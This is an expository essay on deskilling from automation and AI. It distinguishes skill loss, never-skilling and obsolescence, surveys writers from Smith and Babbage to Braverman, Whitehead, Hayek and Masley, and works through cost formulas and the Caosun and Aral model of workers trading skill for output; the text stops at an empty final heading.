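# When automating a task makes its knowledge unnecessary, and when losing the skill is a real cost

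## Deskilling, forgetting and obsolete knowledge

When a machine takes over a task, the people who used to do it stop practising, and people who arrive later may never learn it. Writers on work and technology call this deskilling. Some of it hardly matters. Before mobile phones stored contacts, most people who used a telephone knew the numbers of their family and close friends by heart. Few do now, and almost nobody misses the ability unless their phone is out of battery. Losing other skills can do harm. Doctors examine the bowel with a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. If using the software makes doctors worse at spotting adenomas themselves, patients may suffer when it is missing or wrong. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises one contested study in which the unaided detection rate fell from 28.4%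 to 22.4%.

Both are cases of offloading, which means giving a mental task, or part of one, to a tool. People have always offloaded some tasks, even to each other. In *Will AI stretch our minds—or stunt them?*, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah gives the example of the many couples in which one partner remembers the birthdays and the other knows where the passports are. He calls de-skilling a catchall term for losses that are "some costly, some trivial, some oddly generative".

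### Four meanings of one word

*The AI Deskilling Paradox*, a news article in Communications of the ACM, uses "deskilling" to describe vanishing roles and lower pay, experts whose abilities erode, and juniors who never get to learn from those experts. Crowston and Bolici (2025), in *Deskilling and upskilling with AI systems*, also use it for a levelling of ability between workers. These changes affect different people and require different evidence to detect.

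*Job deskilling* is a change in a job that reduces the skill it requires. Appiah retells a case from the sociologist Richard Sennett, who followed a Boston bakery over two decades. In the 1970s its bakers judged the bread by smell and sight, but by the 1990s their successors were using a touch screen. A job can change in this way without making any worker forget the skill. A baker from the old crew who stayed on to use the screen could still have baked as well as ever at home on the first evening, and a traditional bakery would still have paid for the skill.

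*Skill loss* is a decline in what a person can do unaided, caused by lack of practice, whether or not a machine is involved. *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI* (2026) uses the term "skill decay" for much the same thing. A surgeon who spends three years running a department returns to the operating theatre less skilled, even though surgery has become no easier, hospitals pay as much for it, and trainees still learn it. The same paper warns that professionals may not know how far their skill has decayed and often play it down, so surveys that ask people about their own skill loss may be unreliable.

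*Non-acquisition* means never learning a skill because a machine did the work through which people used to learn it. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) describes a second-year resident, a doctor still in specialist training, who hands in a flawless AI-generated note and then struggles to explain the reasoning behind it. The resident hasn't lost a skill. The senior doctors on the ward can still reason through a case, and the hospital needs that reasoning as much as it did before. The paper distinguishes this "never-skilling" from de-skilling and from "mis-skilling", in which the learner picks up a flawed competence that looks like real learning. Mis-skilling may well be worse than never-skilling, since neither the learner nor the supervisor has reason to look for the gap. A before-and-after test will miss both, because the learner never had the skill to begin with. The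 learner has to be compared with a similar one who trained without the tool.

*Obsolescence* is a fall in the market value of a skill that its holder still has. A telegraph operator could tap out Morse code just as fast the day after the office closed. The economist David Autor (2024) lists farriery, typesetting, fur-trapping and spell-checking as expertise that once earned a premium and is now antiquated or automated. The levelling that Crowston and Bolici mention can also make expertise obsolete in this sense. If a tool lets a novice match an expert, the expert may earn less for the same knowledge.

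These changes often happen together. At the bakery, the job got simpler, and the next crew never learned to bake. But treating the changes as the same leads to bad inferences. Falling pay for translators is evidence about the price of translation, but a translator whose pay has halved may translate as well as ever. A poor score on a test without the tool is evidence that people lost the skill or never learned it, but it doesn't show whether anybody still needed the skill.

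### Skill as an asset

Economists treat skill as a kind of capital. In *Human Capital*, Gary Becker counts schooling, a computer course and even lectures on punctuality as capital, because they raise earnings or bring other benefits over much of a person's life. His earlier paper, *Investment in Human Capital* (Becker 1962), explains that building a skill uses the trainee's time and effort, other people's teaching, and some equipment and materials. The trainee and the employer could have used these to produce something now, but they give up that output in the hope of producing more later.

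In the simplest version, all the training happens in the first period, and competition between firms leads to

$$MP_0' + G = W_0 + C.$$

Here $MP_0'$ is what the trainee could have produced in that period by just working, $W_0$ is the trainee's wage, and $C$ is the full cost of the training, lost output included. $G$ is the firm's later gain, the amount by which the worker's output exceeds the worker's wage in each later period, added up and discounted to the present:

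$$G = \sum_{t=1}^{n-1} \frac{MP_t - W_t}{(1+i)^t},$$

with $i$ the interest rate and $n$ the number of periods.

Who pays for training depends on whether other firms can use the skill. General training raises a worker's productivity in many firms. Becker's example is a machinist trained by the army, whose skills are also valuable to steel and aircraft firms. Rival firms bid the wage up until it equals the worker's new productivity, so the training firm's return, $G$, is zero, and the wage during training is $W_0 = MP_0' - C$. The trainee pays the whole cost by accepting this lower wage.

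Employer-specific training, such as learning how one particular company is organised, doesn't raise the wage the worker could get elsewhere, so the firm can pay for it and keep the return. But the firm loses what it paid if the worker quits, and the worker loses what they paid if the firm fires them. Becker therefore expects them to share both the cost and the return. If the firm collects a fraction $a$ of the return, it bears the same fraction of the cost, and the starting wage is $MP_0' - (1-a)C$. Suppose a trainee could produce 40,000 a year ($MP_0'$) and the training costs 10,000 ($C$). The starting wage is 30,000 with general training, where the worker bears the whole cost, and 36,000 with specific training if the firm takes 60% of the return.

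Becker used this to answer the old complaint that a firm which pays to train its workers benefits its competitors. Nobody can use a skill without the permission of the person who has it, so trainees have a reason to pay for their own training. The US armed forces paid for general skills anyway and did not match civilian wages afterwards, so they lost graduates to civilian employers. Well over 90% of American commercial airline pilots at the time had received much of their training in the military. Becker's answer assumes that trainees have something to offer in return for training. Often this is routine work, which a machine may also be able to do.

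The encyclopedia article *Capital, Human* describes acquired abilities as subject to both depreciation and obsolescence, as machinery is. Becker defines ideal depreciation as the change in an asset's value over a period, whatever the cause, so a single figure can cover both a decline in a worker's skill and a fall in demand for it. Unlike a lathe, which wears out with use, a skill deteriorates mostly through disuse, so keeping it up takes regular practice. Someone who stops memorizing phone numbers gives up practice that would bring almost no benefit. It is harder to weigh practice against benefit for the doctor, because much of the benefit of a sharp eye goes to the patient.

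### Jobs as bundles of tasks

A machine seldom takes over a whole occupation at once, so economists often describe a job as a bundle of tasks. A colonoscopy involves steering the camera, spotting growths, deciding which to remove, removing them and explaining the result to the patient. The marking software does part of the spotting.

The skill a job requires after automation depends on which tasks remain. Autor points out that most air traffic controllers could fill in as crossing guards, but crossing guards could not fill in as controllers. If a machine took over the controllers' paperwork, the job would be as hard to enter as before, and a larger share of the work would be difficult. If the machine instead took over keeping aircraft apart, many more people could do the remaining work, and the controllers' expertise would no longer earn them higher pay.

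Much of the dispute about AI and skill arises because one skill usually serves several tasks. Doctors use the same skill to find an adenoma, to notice when the software has marked a fold of healthy tissue, and to teach trainees. So automating one task can remove the practice that the others depend on, even if those aren't automated.

### What earlier writers thought workers lost

Adam Smith argued in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that workers who spend their lives on one or two simple operations lose the habit of thinking their way out of difficulties, because they never meet any. He thought they generally became about as "stupid and ignorant" as a person can be. In his view the loss extended far beyond their trade, to conversation, tender feeling, judgement in private life, and the capacity to judge the country's interests or defend it in war. He expected this to happen to the labouring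 poor, "the great body of the people", unless the government took some pains to prevent it. Appiah describes a related modern idea, constitutive de-skilling, which is the erosion of capacities such as judgement and imagination that people exercise daily rather than merely hold in reserve.

Charles Babbage, the English mathematician who designed mechanical calculating engines, studied the cost of pin-making about half a century after Smith. Making a pound of pins took ten people a combined total of just over seven and a half hours and cost about 13 pence in wages. A boy who helped to make the heads earned 4½ pence a day, while the man who whitened the finished pins earned 72 pence. If one person made the whole pin, the employer would need someone capable of the hardest step and would have to pay that rate for the easy steps too, raising the cost of a pound of pins to about 46 pence. Splitting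 the work lets the employer pay only for the skill each step needs. Babbage's analysis is close to the task view of jobs, but it also assigns a wage to each task.

Babbage thought the principle worked equally well for mental labour. In revolutionary France, the engineer Gaspard de Prony led a team that computed an enormous set of mathematical tables. Five or six leading mathematicians chose the formulas, seven or eight competent ones turned them into numbers, and a third group of sixty to eighty people only added and subtracted. Nine-tenths of the third group knew no other arithmetic, and they usually made fewer errors than those who knew more. Babbage expected a calculating engine to replace that whole group.

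He counted all this as a saving and mentioned almost in passing what workers gave up. Witnesses had told a House of Commons committee that watchmaking had 102 branches, and that a boy apprenticed to one could not work in another without further instruction. Only the watch-finisher, who put the parts together, could work outside his own department. The other workers' failure to learn the rest of the trade would now be called non-acquisition, although no machine had taken over the work.

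Karl Marx, in *Capital Volume One* (1867), described skill loss in the strict sense. Tailors and locksmiths who moved into a carriage workshop worked only on carriages, and each gradually lost, "through want of practice", the ability to carry on his old craft in full. Unlike Babbage, Marx cared where the knowledge went, and he wrote that what the workers lost was "concentrated in the capital that employs them". Craftsmen had once sold their labour because they lacked materials and tools, but the new specialists could not have made a whole product even with them, so they needed the workshop more than ever.

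Harry Braverman turned this into a thesis about modern management in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), drawing mainly on Frederick Taylor, the American engineer behind "scientific management". Starting in 1880, Taylor ran at least 30,000 metal-cutting trials over twenty-six years to find the best combination of twelve variables, such as the hardness of the metal and the depth of the cut. He put the results into a slide rule, and his machinists then had to follow instructions derived from it instead of using their own judgement. Braverman saw a general method in this. Management gathers what the workers know, moves all the planning into an office ("conception", as opposed to "execution"), and uses its monopoly of the knowledge to control each step of the work. In Braverman's view, the aims were control and cheap labour. For the second, he could quote Taylor's statement that the system would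 not reach its full possibilities until men "of smaller calibre and attainments", and therefore cheaper, ran almost all the machines.

Taylor defended his system by arguing that it let a labourer do work that had once needed a machinist, at better pay, while the machinist could rise to foreman. Braverman granted that this happened to some workers in growing industries, but he thought it hid a long decline for the working class as a whole. He thought people failed to see the decline because the standard for calling work "skilled" fell along with the skill that jobs required. Economists have since tested the thesis against records of wages and occupations. Braverman's point about the standard makes the results hard to interpret, since a rise in the number of "skilled" jobs can always be attributed to a looser definition.

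None of the four considers, in these passages, that the employer might one day need the old craft again. Taylor had little reason to, because the knowledge was on file in his planning office. But his method works only for know-how that somebody can write down. People learn the rest, called tacit knowledge, through practice or by working beside an expert, so the employer has no written record of it when the last person who has it retires.

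### Was it worth having, and who pays?

Whether deskilling is a real loss depends partly on whether the skill was still worth having once the machine could do the task. *The fundamental skills approach to deskilling* (2026), a conference paper in philosophy, starts from the intuition that there is nothing wrong with using a robot vacuum cleaner or a pocket calculator, but something wrong with having a language model write one's first academic essay. It draws on the philosophy of education to argue that people should avoid deskilling in certain "fundamental skills". Economists would more likely ask what the skill still earns or what harm it prevents, and how much practice it takes to maintain. The two approaches can lead to different conclusions, for instance about a skill that is central to a person's education but that no employer will ever pay for.

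The other question is whether losing the skill does harm later. Appiah writes of reserves, "abilities you seldom need but must have when things go wrong", and adds that in many cases only some people need to have them. The harm then depends on how often things go wrong, whether anyone within reach can still do the task, and how fast the others could relearn it. It may also fall on somebody else. People who forget phone numbers are themselves stuck when their phone battery dies, but a doctor who misses an adenoma can harm the patient and may never hear about it.

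## The argument that dropping unneeded knowledge is a net gain

The argument for letting a skill go is that learning it and keeping it in practice take time and effort, which people mostly put in to get a result. They memorised phone numbers, for example, so that they could call their friends. If people can now reliably get the same result without the knowledge, they are better off if they stop learning and practising the skill and use the time for something more valuable.

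Hardly anyone disputes this argument for phone numbers, but people disagree about how much other knowledge it applies to. A skill may have benefits beyond the result the machine produces, the machine may be less reliable than it seems, and people may not use the time they save well.

### Whitehead on notation, Hayek on prices

Defenders of the argument often quote Alfred North Whitehead, the English mathematician and philosopher. In *An Introduction to Mathematics* (1911), he called it a "profoundly erroneous truism" that people should make a habit of thinking about what they do. He wrote that civilisation advances "by extending the number of important operations which we can perform without thinking ..."

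Whitehead was writing about notation at that point in the book. Before Arabic numerals reached Europe, multiplication was hard, and dividing even whole numbers took serious mathematical talent. He thought an ancient Greek mathematician would have been amazed that much of the population of Western Europe could now divide numbers of any size. Arabic numerals make this possible because a digit's position shows its value, which lets people divide by following a routine. Algebra saves thought in the same way. Anyone who sees $x + y = y + x$ can swap the terms by eye, whereas the same rule in words takes a long sentence and some concentration. Whitehead compared acts of thought to cavalry charges in a battle, which are limited in number, require fresh horses, and should be saved for decisive moments.

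Whitehead's main example is Arabic numerals, which involve no machine, although according to *A review of Alfred North Whitehead's "Introduction to Mathematics"* (2024), his sentence about civilisation foretold the rise of automation. A schoolchild who divides with Arabic numerals has learned to divide, and can do it anywhere with a pencil. Because of the notation, a great many people learned to divide who otherwise never would have.

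Michael, in *AI Is Not Conscious, But It Is Becoming Our Unconscious*, makes a similar objection to people who quote Whitehead in favour of handing mental work to AI. A routine that someone has mastered stays with that person. Michael compares this to sport, where beginners must repeat tedious drills until the movements are automatic before they can play creatively. An athlete who had a machine do the drills would never get to the exciting parts of the game. Whitehead's sentence is loose enough to include work done by machines, but his evidence is mostly about people who mastered the routine themselves. He does give one example of people letting a skill go, apparently without harm to their work. He observed that mathematicians who work with letters instead of particular numbers do very little arithmetic, and that many of them dislike it and aren't especially good at it.

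The economist Friedrich Hayek applied the idea to knowledge that people never acquire. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) supposes that tin has become scarce, either because somebody has found a new use for it or because a source of supply has gone. The people who use tin don't need to know which. The price rises, they use less tin or switch to substitutes, the substitutes become scarcer, and the adjustment spreads through the whole economy. Tens of thousands of people use tin more sparingly, though perhaps only a handful know the cause. For Hayek, the most significant fact about the price system is "how little the individual participants need to know" to do the right thing. He then quotes Whitehead and extends the point to social life in general, where people constantly rely on "formulas, symbols, and rules whose meaning we do not understand" and so benefit from knowledge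 they don't have themselves.

The tin example supports the argument better than long division does, because tin users benefit without ever learning why tin became scarce. But the price moves only because some people hear of the new use or the lost supply directly and change what they buy and sell. Much of Hayek's essay defends this sort of local knowledge, which he thought economists undervalued and no central office could collect. If nobody knew anything about tin except its price, the price would carry no information. Any one person can safely be ignorant of the tin trade because others aren't, so the example is less reassuring when a machine takes over a task from everyone who used to do it.

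### Is there a fixed amount of thinking to do?

Masley argues in *The lump of cognition fallacy* that handing some thinking to a chatbot doesn't simply make a person think less, as people who worry about chatbots often assume. Masley compares this assumption to the lump of labour fallacy in economics, the belief that an economy contains a fixed amount of work, so that any job an immigrant takes is one fewer for everybody else. In fact, work creates more work. A new car factory needs mechanics, and the mechanics need tools. Masley credits Louis Anslow, who runs the Pessimists Archive, a collection of old alarms about new technology, with extending the idea to thought. The lump of cognition fallacy is the belief that there is a fixed amount of thinking to do, so that whatever thinking a chatbot does leaves less for the user.

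Most of Masley's examples are of thinking that people already leave to others without anyone minding. Someone who watches a film lets other people invent the story, write the music and choose the lighting, and comes away with more to think about than if they had shut their eyes and made up a story. Street addresses, keyboards and supermarkets follow standard layouts so that people can use them with hardly a thought. If there were a fixed amount of thinking to do, people today would think far less than their ancestors, who needed much more of their attention just to get through the day, and Masley considers that plainly false. He also draws on the philosophical idea of the extended mind, which holds that some things around a person, such as the contact list in a phone, can count as part of that person's mind. On this view, it hardly matters whether a friend's number is in the brain or in the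 phone.

His own uses of chatbots follow the same pattern. Recipes from other people let him cook more ambitious dishes than he could devise himself. A chatbot gathers sources for his research, and he reads and checks them. But he doesn't think all outsourcing is harmless. According to Masley, it is bad to outsource thinking that

- builds tacit knowledge the person will need later, as homework does;
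- expresses care for someone else, such as helping a partner who wants attention as much as a solution;
- is a valuable experience in itself, like turning a film over in one's mind afterwards;
- would be deceptive to fake, such as messages on a dating app;
- concerns a problem that is "deathly important to get right", when one doesn't fully trust whoever would take it over.

With these exceptions, the essay makes a much narrower claim than its title suggests. The fallacy is real, but avoiding it shows only that the total amount of thinking needn't fall. Some typesetters lost their trade to automation even though there is no fixed lump of labour. Similarly, a person can think as much as ever and still lose the ability to read a map.

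*Outsourcing thinking*, a January 2026 blog post replying to Masley, largely accepts the list but disagrees about how much of life it covers. Masley's example of work that builds knowledge is homework, which a teacher sets for that purpose. The post is more concerned with dull, repetitive work that nobody thinks of as learning. Its author once studied jazz piano and tried to learn improvisation by improvising, but played nearly the same riffs every time. A tutor explained that the trick was to memorise existing tunes, repeatedly, to build a stock of phrases and chord progressions to recombine. The author concludes that people, unlike computers, can't separate storing knowledge from using it, because memorising things is a large part of learning to use them.

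The reply applies this to office work. A researcher who gives all of a project's administration to a chatbot gains time for research, but loses some of their sense of owning the project and some of the background for its big decisions. This would happen even if the chatbot did the administration perfectly, so unlike the usual worry about breakdowns, this objection applies however reliable the machine is.

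According to the reply, the lump of cognition is indeed a fallacy, since there is no finite pool of thinking to drain. But it is also a fallacy to believe that what people think about doesn't matter so long as they think about something. The reply also has a good answer to the point about standard layouts. If keyboards had a different layout, people would learn it and soon think no more about typing than they do now. They would have to think more only if the layout kept changing.

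Still, the piano story is one person's recollection, and project administration may have little in common with learning tunes. Some dull work surely teaches nothing after the first month. The two writers also disagree less than they seem to, because the reply largely exempts "functional text", such as recipes and computer code, from its objections to machine writing, and recipes are among Masley's main examples.

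People may also be bad at judging whether they would gain from giving up a skill. In *AI and Individuality*, Hedoin quotes a writer who could immediately describe the loss from a change, which reduced a capacity exercised for years, but could see the benefit only in hindsight. Someone deciding whether to give up a skill can name the skill, but not the ideas they will have in the time it frees. That would make people too reluctant to give up skills. But Hedoin adds that AI may also change how people make ideas their own, and that kind of harm is harder to describe than a lost skill.

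### Which part of the work the tool does

In *Offloading?*, Paul Kirschner, who has studied how diagrams and other aids reduce the load on working memory, objects to calling AI a tool for offloading. He keeps that word for cases like writing down the intermediate steps of a maths problem, which frees working memory to carry on solving it. When a chatbot drafts an email or works out an argument, he calls it outsourcing, as when a company hands its payroll to another firm. Kirschner grants that this can be extremely useful, but it removes practice, and he expects people who do it routinely to weaken in the skill or never develop it. People who write a draft themselves and ask AI to criticise it still get the practice.

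Whether a tool supports thinking or replaces it depends on the skill in question, so the line is harder to draw than this suggests. Kirschner's own essay describes calculators both ways, first as tools that leave the thinking to the user and later as something people use in place of calculating. Both descriptions are right, but for different people. An engineer with a calculator still decides what to calculate, and so is still practising engineering, while a child who uses one when they are meant to be learning arithmetic is no longer practising arithmetic.

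Psychologists generally call all of this "offloading". In *Is AI making us stupid?*, Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) apply the term to any outside support that reduces a person's mental work, from calculators to chatbots, and expect the effect to depend on the form it takes. For example, a student with a maths problem has very different amounts of work left to do depending on whether they let the AI submit an answer, review its solution, ask for an explanation as well, or ask only for a suggestion about how to approach the problem.

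How much practice disappears is a separate question from whether anyone will miss it. Appiah's distinction between reserves and everyday capacities is more useful for the second question. Losing a reserve does no harm until an emergency, whereas losing judgement, an everyday capacity, does harm immediately, in nearly everything a person does. Knowing phone numbers by heart is barely a reserve and isn't judgement, so losing it is acceptable.

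### The cost comparison

These considerations fit into one sum. For a given skill, the net gain per year from automating the task and letting the skill go is

$$N = B - pC - V - E.$$

$B$ is the yearly gain from automation after paying for the machine, including the value of the hours no longer spent on practice. $p$ is the chance that someone needs the skill during the year anyway, and $C$ is the cost of not having it then. If there is no time to relearn the skill, $C$ is the whole loss from lacking it. If there is time, $C$ is the lower of that loss and the cost of relearning. $V$ is the skill's yearly value as an input to other skills, and $E$ is the cost to other people. Dropping the skill is a net gain when $N$ is positive.

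Two invented cases show how much the result can vary. Suppose a small firm stops doing its accounts by hand because software saves it 5,000 dollars a year. Each year there is a 2% chance that someone will have to do them by hand again, which would require a 2,000-dollar refresher course. The expected cost is 2% of 2,000, or 40 dollars, so the firm gains 4,960 dollars a year if $V$ and $E$ are zero. Now suppose a control system in a chemical plant also saves 5,000 dollars a year, but each year there is a 5% chance that it fails and an operator has to shut the plant down by hand within minutes. If the operator can't, the plant loses 1 million dollars. The expected cost of losing the skill is 50,000 dollars a year, so the plant is 45,000 dollars a year worse off.

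The plant is only two and a half times as likely as the firm to need the skill, but lacking it then costs 500 times as much, mainly because nobody has time to relearn. The firm would gain from dropping the skill even if it needed it every year, since it could pay for the course each time and still keep 3,000 dollars. The plant would break even only if failures happened just once in 200 years.

So far the sum treats automating the task and dropping the skill as a single decision, but often they are separate. Suppose that drills costing 3,000 dollars a year would keep the plant's operators able to shut it down by hand. The plant could then use the control system and run the drills, and it would gain 2,000 dollars a year. More generally, let $K$ be the yearly cost of enough practice to keep the skill. Automating with practice gives $B - K$, and automating without it gives $B - pC - V - E$, so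 the practice is worthwhile whenever

$$K < pC + V + E.$$

$B$ has dropped out, so a large saving is a good reason to use the machine but doesn't affect whether people should also forget how to do the work. The argument for dropping knowledge depends on its first premise, that knowledge is expensive to keep. The argument still holds for the firm's accounts, because any useful course of practice costs at least 40 dollars a year.

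$K$ varies between people. For newcomers it includes the cost of learning the skill, so the plant might sensibly keep its experienced operators in practice until they retire, and train no one new. Appiah says only some people need to keep the skill in reserve, which lowers the total cost, but this works only if emergencies don't happen in too many places at once. One person who can still do accounts by hand is enough when a single office's computer breaks, but not when the same software fails in every office in the city.

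$V$ is probably the hardest term to estimate, and much of the disagreement between Masley and *Outsourcing thinking* is about its size. Cash and colleagues give a reason to think it is limited. They distinguish skills, such as arithmetic, from basic cognitive abilities, such as working memory and attention, which many skills draw on. They expect a skill to decay when people offload it entirely, but think the basic abilities may decay less. Their evidence is indirect. In studies of cognitive training, people who practise a mental task get better at that task and at little else, so basic abilities seem hard to change. If disuse also has little effect on them, giving up one skill harms only the other tasks that use that skill. But schooling does seem to change basic abilities modestly, and Cash and colleagues treat the effect of years of offloading, especially from early childhood, as an open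 question.

The term $E$ raises the question of who decides to give up a skill. In *On deskilling, mis-skilling, and never-skilling*, Belshaw (2026) asks whether replacing long division with a calculator is unlearning or deskilling, and suggests that it depends on who is telling the story. Belshaw's working definition of unlearning is "deskilling you choose", where the skill no longer has any value to you. This definition works well for long division, because the person who gives it up also bears the consequences, but less well for a doctor's ability to spot adenomas, which matters mostly to the patient. When an employer automates part of a job without asking, the employer collects $B$, while the worker may lose practice in a skill that other firms would still have paid for. People who don't bear $pC$ or $E$ will tend to let skills go too easily when the decision is theirs.

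### Losses that the sum leaves out

Only two of Masley's five conditions fit well into the sum. Tacit knowledge that a person will need later counts toward $V$ and $pC$, and a problem that is deathly important to get right has a large $C$. With care for others, honesty about oneself and experiences worth having, the thinking is part of the purpose. The argument for dropping knowledge doesn't apply to these three because it assumes that the knowledge is a means to another result.

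*Outsourcing thinking* finds many more of these cases than Masley does. It extends his remark about dating apps to personal communication in general, because readers expect the words to be the sender's own and changing the phrasing changes the message. Planning a holiday or a party, which chatbot companies advertise as something to hand over, may be an experience worth having. A chatbot could congratulate a friend on every birthday, but remembering the date involves thinking about the friend, which helps to keep up the friendship. This is a fair criticism of the extended-mind view, at least in Masley's version, in which information only needs to be available when someone wants it.

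The author admits that the case rests partly on values and doesn't depend on research into efficiency or cognitive ability, so even a perfect experiment on skill loss wouldn't settle it. An economist could put a price on each of these losses, perhaps by asking people what they would pay to avoid them, but the figure would only measure how much those people cared about writing their own letters.

*The fundamental skills approach to deskilling* tries more systematically to identify skills worth keeping whatever they earn. It defines fundamental skills as those that make up individual or collective autonomy. They include the general capacity to make informed decisions over a lifetime, the skills that democratic decision-making requires, and capacities that AI cannot simulate, among which the paper counts moral cognition. Including that last group is risky because its membership depends on what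 AI can do. One of the paper's four arguments concerns an electromagnetic pulse, which could knock out electronics over a wide area. This is a reason to keep skills as a fallback, and the sum can include it. But the paper's appeals to the value of autonomy and to a young person's right to an open future, roughly one with many kinds of life still available, would hold even if the machines never failed.

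Michael has a related worry about collective autonomy, and compares Whitehead with the political philosopher Hannah Arendt, who in 1958 proposed "to think what we are doing". Arendt feared that people might come to do things they could no longer think and speak about, and would then need machines to think and speak for them. Michael writes that such people would no longer be governing themselves in any meaningful sense. If this ever happened, it would probably be through the loss of many skills together, and someone who considered one skill at a time could approve each loss.

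## Models of a worker who trades skill for output

Becker's trainees give up output now to produce more later. A worker who hands part of the job to an AI may be making the reverse trade, raising output immediately but losing skill over the following years. The cost comparison assumes that people either keep a skill or drop it, and it uses an average year. Several models from 2025 and 2026 include gradual skill decline and the timing of each gain and loss. In most of them, skill matters on ordinary days as well as in emergencies.

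### Output now, skill later

Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, imagine a decision-maker who chooses how much of a worker's job to do with AI. The share, $u$, runs from 0 (no AI) to 1 (full automation). A worker with skill $S$ produces $S$ units a year without AI. With it, output is

$$p = (1-u)S + (\alpha + \beta S - \gamma u)\,u.$$

The first term is the work the person still does unaided, and the second is what the AI contributes. Within the second term, $\alpha$ is the benefit that is the same for everybody, and $\beta S$ is the benefit that depends on skill, since a skilled worker asks the AI better questions and catches more of its mistakes. The $\gamma$ term makes each increase in AI use less useful than the last, because people hand over the easiest tasks first.

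$\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on both the tool and how people use it. When a language model fills in a report template, a senior partner gets little more out of it than a first-year associate, so $\alpha$ is high and $\beta$ is low. In client strategy, the same model does little by itself, but a veteran consultant can get a lot from it.

Skill changes according to

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = \kappa(1-u)(\bar S - S) - \kappa u S,$$

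where $\bar S$ is the worker's full skill, the most they could ever reach, and $\kappa$ is the speed of both learning and forgetting. Practice closes the gap to full skill, and AI use makes the existing skill fade. If usage stays constant, skill settles at $\bar S(1-u)$, so an analyst who does half of the work with AI ends up with half of their full skill. This rule is a convenient simplification, and Caosun and Aral did not estimate it from data.

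Finally, the decision-maker adds up all future output, giving later years less weight according to a discount rate $\delta$. With $\delta = 0.1$, output ten years from now counts a little over a third as much as output today. If a fully skilled worker produces 1 unit a year forever without AI, the discounted total is 10 units.

### Why a well-informed person would still adopt

One example sets $\beta = 1$, $\gamma = 1$, $\kappa = 0.3$, $\delta = 0.1$ and full skill to 1. Output then simplifies to $S + \alpha u - u^2$, so each unit of skill adds one unit of output, however much AI the worker uses.

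For a fully skilled worker, the first bit of AI raises output by $\alpha$ per unit of use. It also drains skill at a rate of 0.3 a year per unit of use. Each unit of skill is worth $1/(\delta+\kappa) = 2.5$, because its advantage fades at rate $\kappa$ and the decision-maker discounts what remains at rate $\delta$. The drain therefore costs 0.3 × 2.5, or 0.75. AI is worth using only if $\alpha$ exceeds 0.75, and the best level of use is

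$$u^* = \frac{\alpha - 0.75}{2}.$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the worker should do 12.5% of the work with AI. Output rises from 1.00 to about 1.11 on the first day. Skill then declines towards 0.875, and output falls with it to about 0.98. After roughly seven years, output drops below its original level and stays there.

Adopting AI is still rational, because total discounted value is about 10.16, against 10 without AI. The extra output of the first seven years is worth 0.215 at the moment of adoption, while the shortfall in all later years is worth only 0.059 because it is small and distant. Caosun and Aral conclude that warning people about skill loss won't prevent it, since even someone who foresees all the consequences would adopt AI.

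| $\alpha$ | Work done with AI | Output at adoption | Long-run skill | Long-run output | Total discounted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0% | 1.00 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 10.00 |
| 1.00 | 12.5% | 1.11 | 0.875 | 0.98 | 10.16 |
| 1.25 | 25% | 1.25 | 0.750 | 1.00 | 10.63 |
| 1.50 | 37.5% | 1.42 | 0.625 | 1.05 | 11.41 |

When $\alpha$ is between the thresholds of 0.75 and 1.25, the worker ends up producing less than before. Above 1.25, output is higher in the long run as well, even though skill is lower still. For some values between the thresholds, using AI less would have avoided the loss. With $\alpha = 1.2$, a worker who used AI for 10% of the work would settle at an output of 1.01, but the plan with the highest discounted value is to use it for 22.5% and settle at 0.99.

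### When the loss becomes a trap

Caosun and Aral use "trap" only for cases where AI makes the worker's lifetime welfare, measured at the worker's own discount rate, lower than it would have been without AI. Workers who choose how much to use AI and account for all the consequences can't fall into a trap, because they could choose not to use it. A trap therefore requires that whoever decides how much AI is used doesn't fully account for the consequences to the worker.

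One such gap is impatience. In the worked case with $\alpha = 1$, a constant level of use $u$ gives the worker a total value of

$$10 + 2.5u - 10u^2.$$

The worker's total is highest at 12.5% usage and falls below 10 once usage passes 25%. A manager with a discount rate above 0.3 picks more than 25%. For example, a manager who expects to stay about three years, and so discounts at 0.33, picks 26%. Output then starts at 1.19 and ends at 0.93, and the worker's total is 9.97, just inside the trap.

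Caosun and Aral illustrate impatience with a different case ($\alpha = 0.8$, $\beta = 1.3$), in which the same manager chooses 26% usage and a worker with a ten-year horizon would choose 14%. The worker's skill ends at 0.75 under the manager's plan and 0.86 under their own. This isn't a trap by Caosun and Aral's definition, because the worker's totals work out to about 10.07 under the manager's plan and 10.25 under their own, both above the 10 they would get without AI. Any impatience leaves the worker worse off than they could have been, but it takes quite a lot to leave them worse off than before AI.

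These totals also count everything the job produces as going to the worker. If the employer keeps the early gains and the worker's pay stays flat, the worker loses skill without compensation, and the trap covers many more cases than the formula implies.

The other gap arises when skill has value outside the job, even if the manager is as patient as the worker. The worker may use the skill for side projects, to get hired elsewhere, or to understand things without help. In the worked case, 12.5% usage raises discounted output by 0.156 but lowers discounted skill by 0.94. So if a unit of skill is worth more than a sixth as much outside the job as in it, the worker loses overall. Caosun and Aral compare a software engineer in a city with many employers, whose coding ability makes it easier to leave any one job, with an engineer in a company town, who has much less reason to object.

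### Experts and novices

When $\beta$ is above 1, skilled workers gain the most from AI and use it the most. An expert who relies on AI loses some skill, so they gain less from using it and go back to practising. Workers with the same potential end up at the same skill level, wherever they started.

When $\beta$ is below 1, novices gain most from AI, so they use it heavily. This keeps their skill low, which makes AI even more attractive. Experts use it little and keep improving. If this feedback is strong enough, the two groups diverge permanently. Caosun and Aral give an example with full skill at 5, $\alpha = 2.5$, $\beta = 0.3$ and slow learning ($\kappa = 0.1$), as in an occupation where expertise takes about a decade to build. Workers who start below a skill of about 1.67 eventually fall to zero, and those who start above it reach 5.

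The example's threshold of 1.67 follows from a rule that maximises output at each moment and puts no value on future skill. Someone who discounted at the 10% listed for the example would not let a novice's skill fall to zero, because a complete beginner who practised without AI would produce output worth 25 in total, against 15 from permanent automation. At the impatient manager's 33%, automation is the better plan, worth about 4.5 against 3.5 for practice. So the example shows that juniors can lose their skill when someone short-sighted, whether a manager or a junior with a deadline, decides how much to automate, but not that a low $\beta$ is enough to cause that loss.

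### When a better tool lowers output

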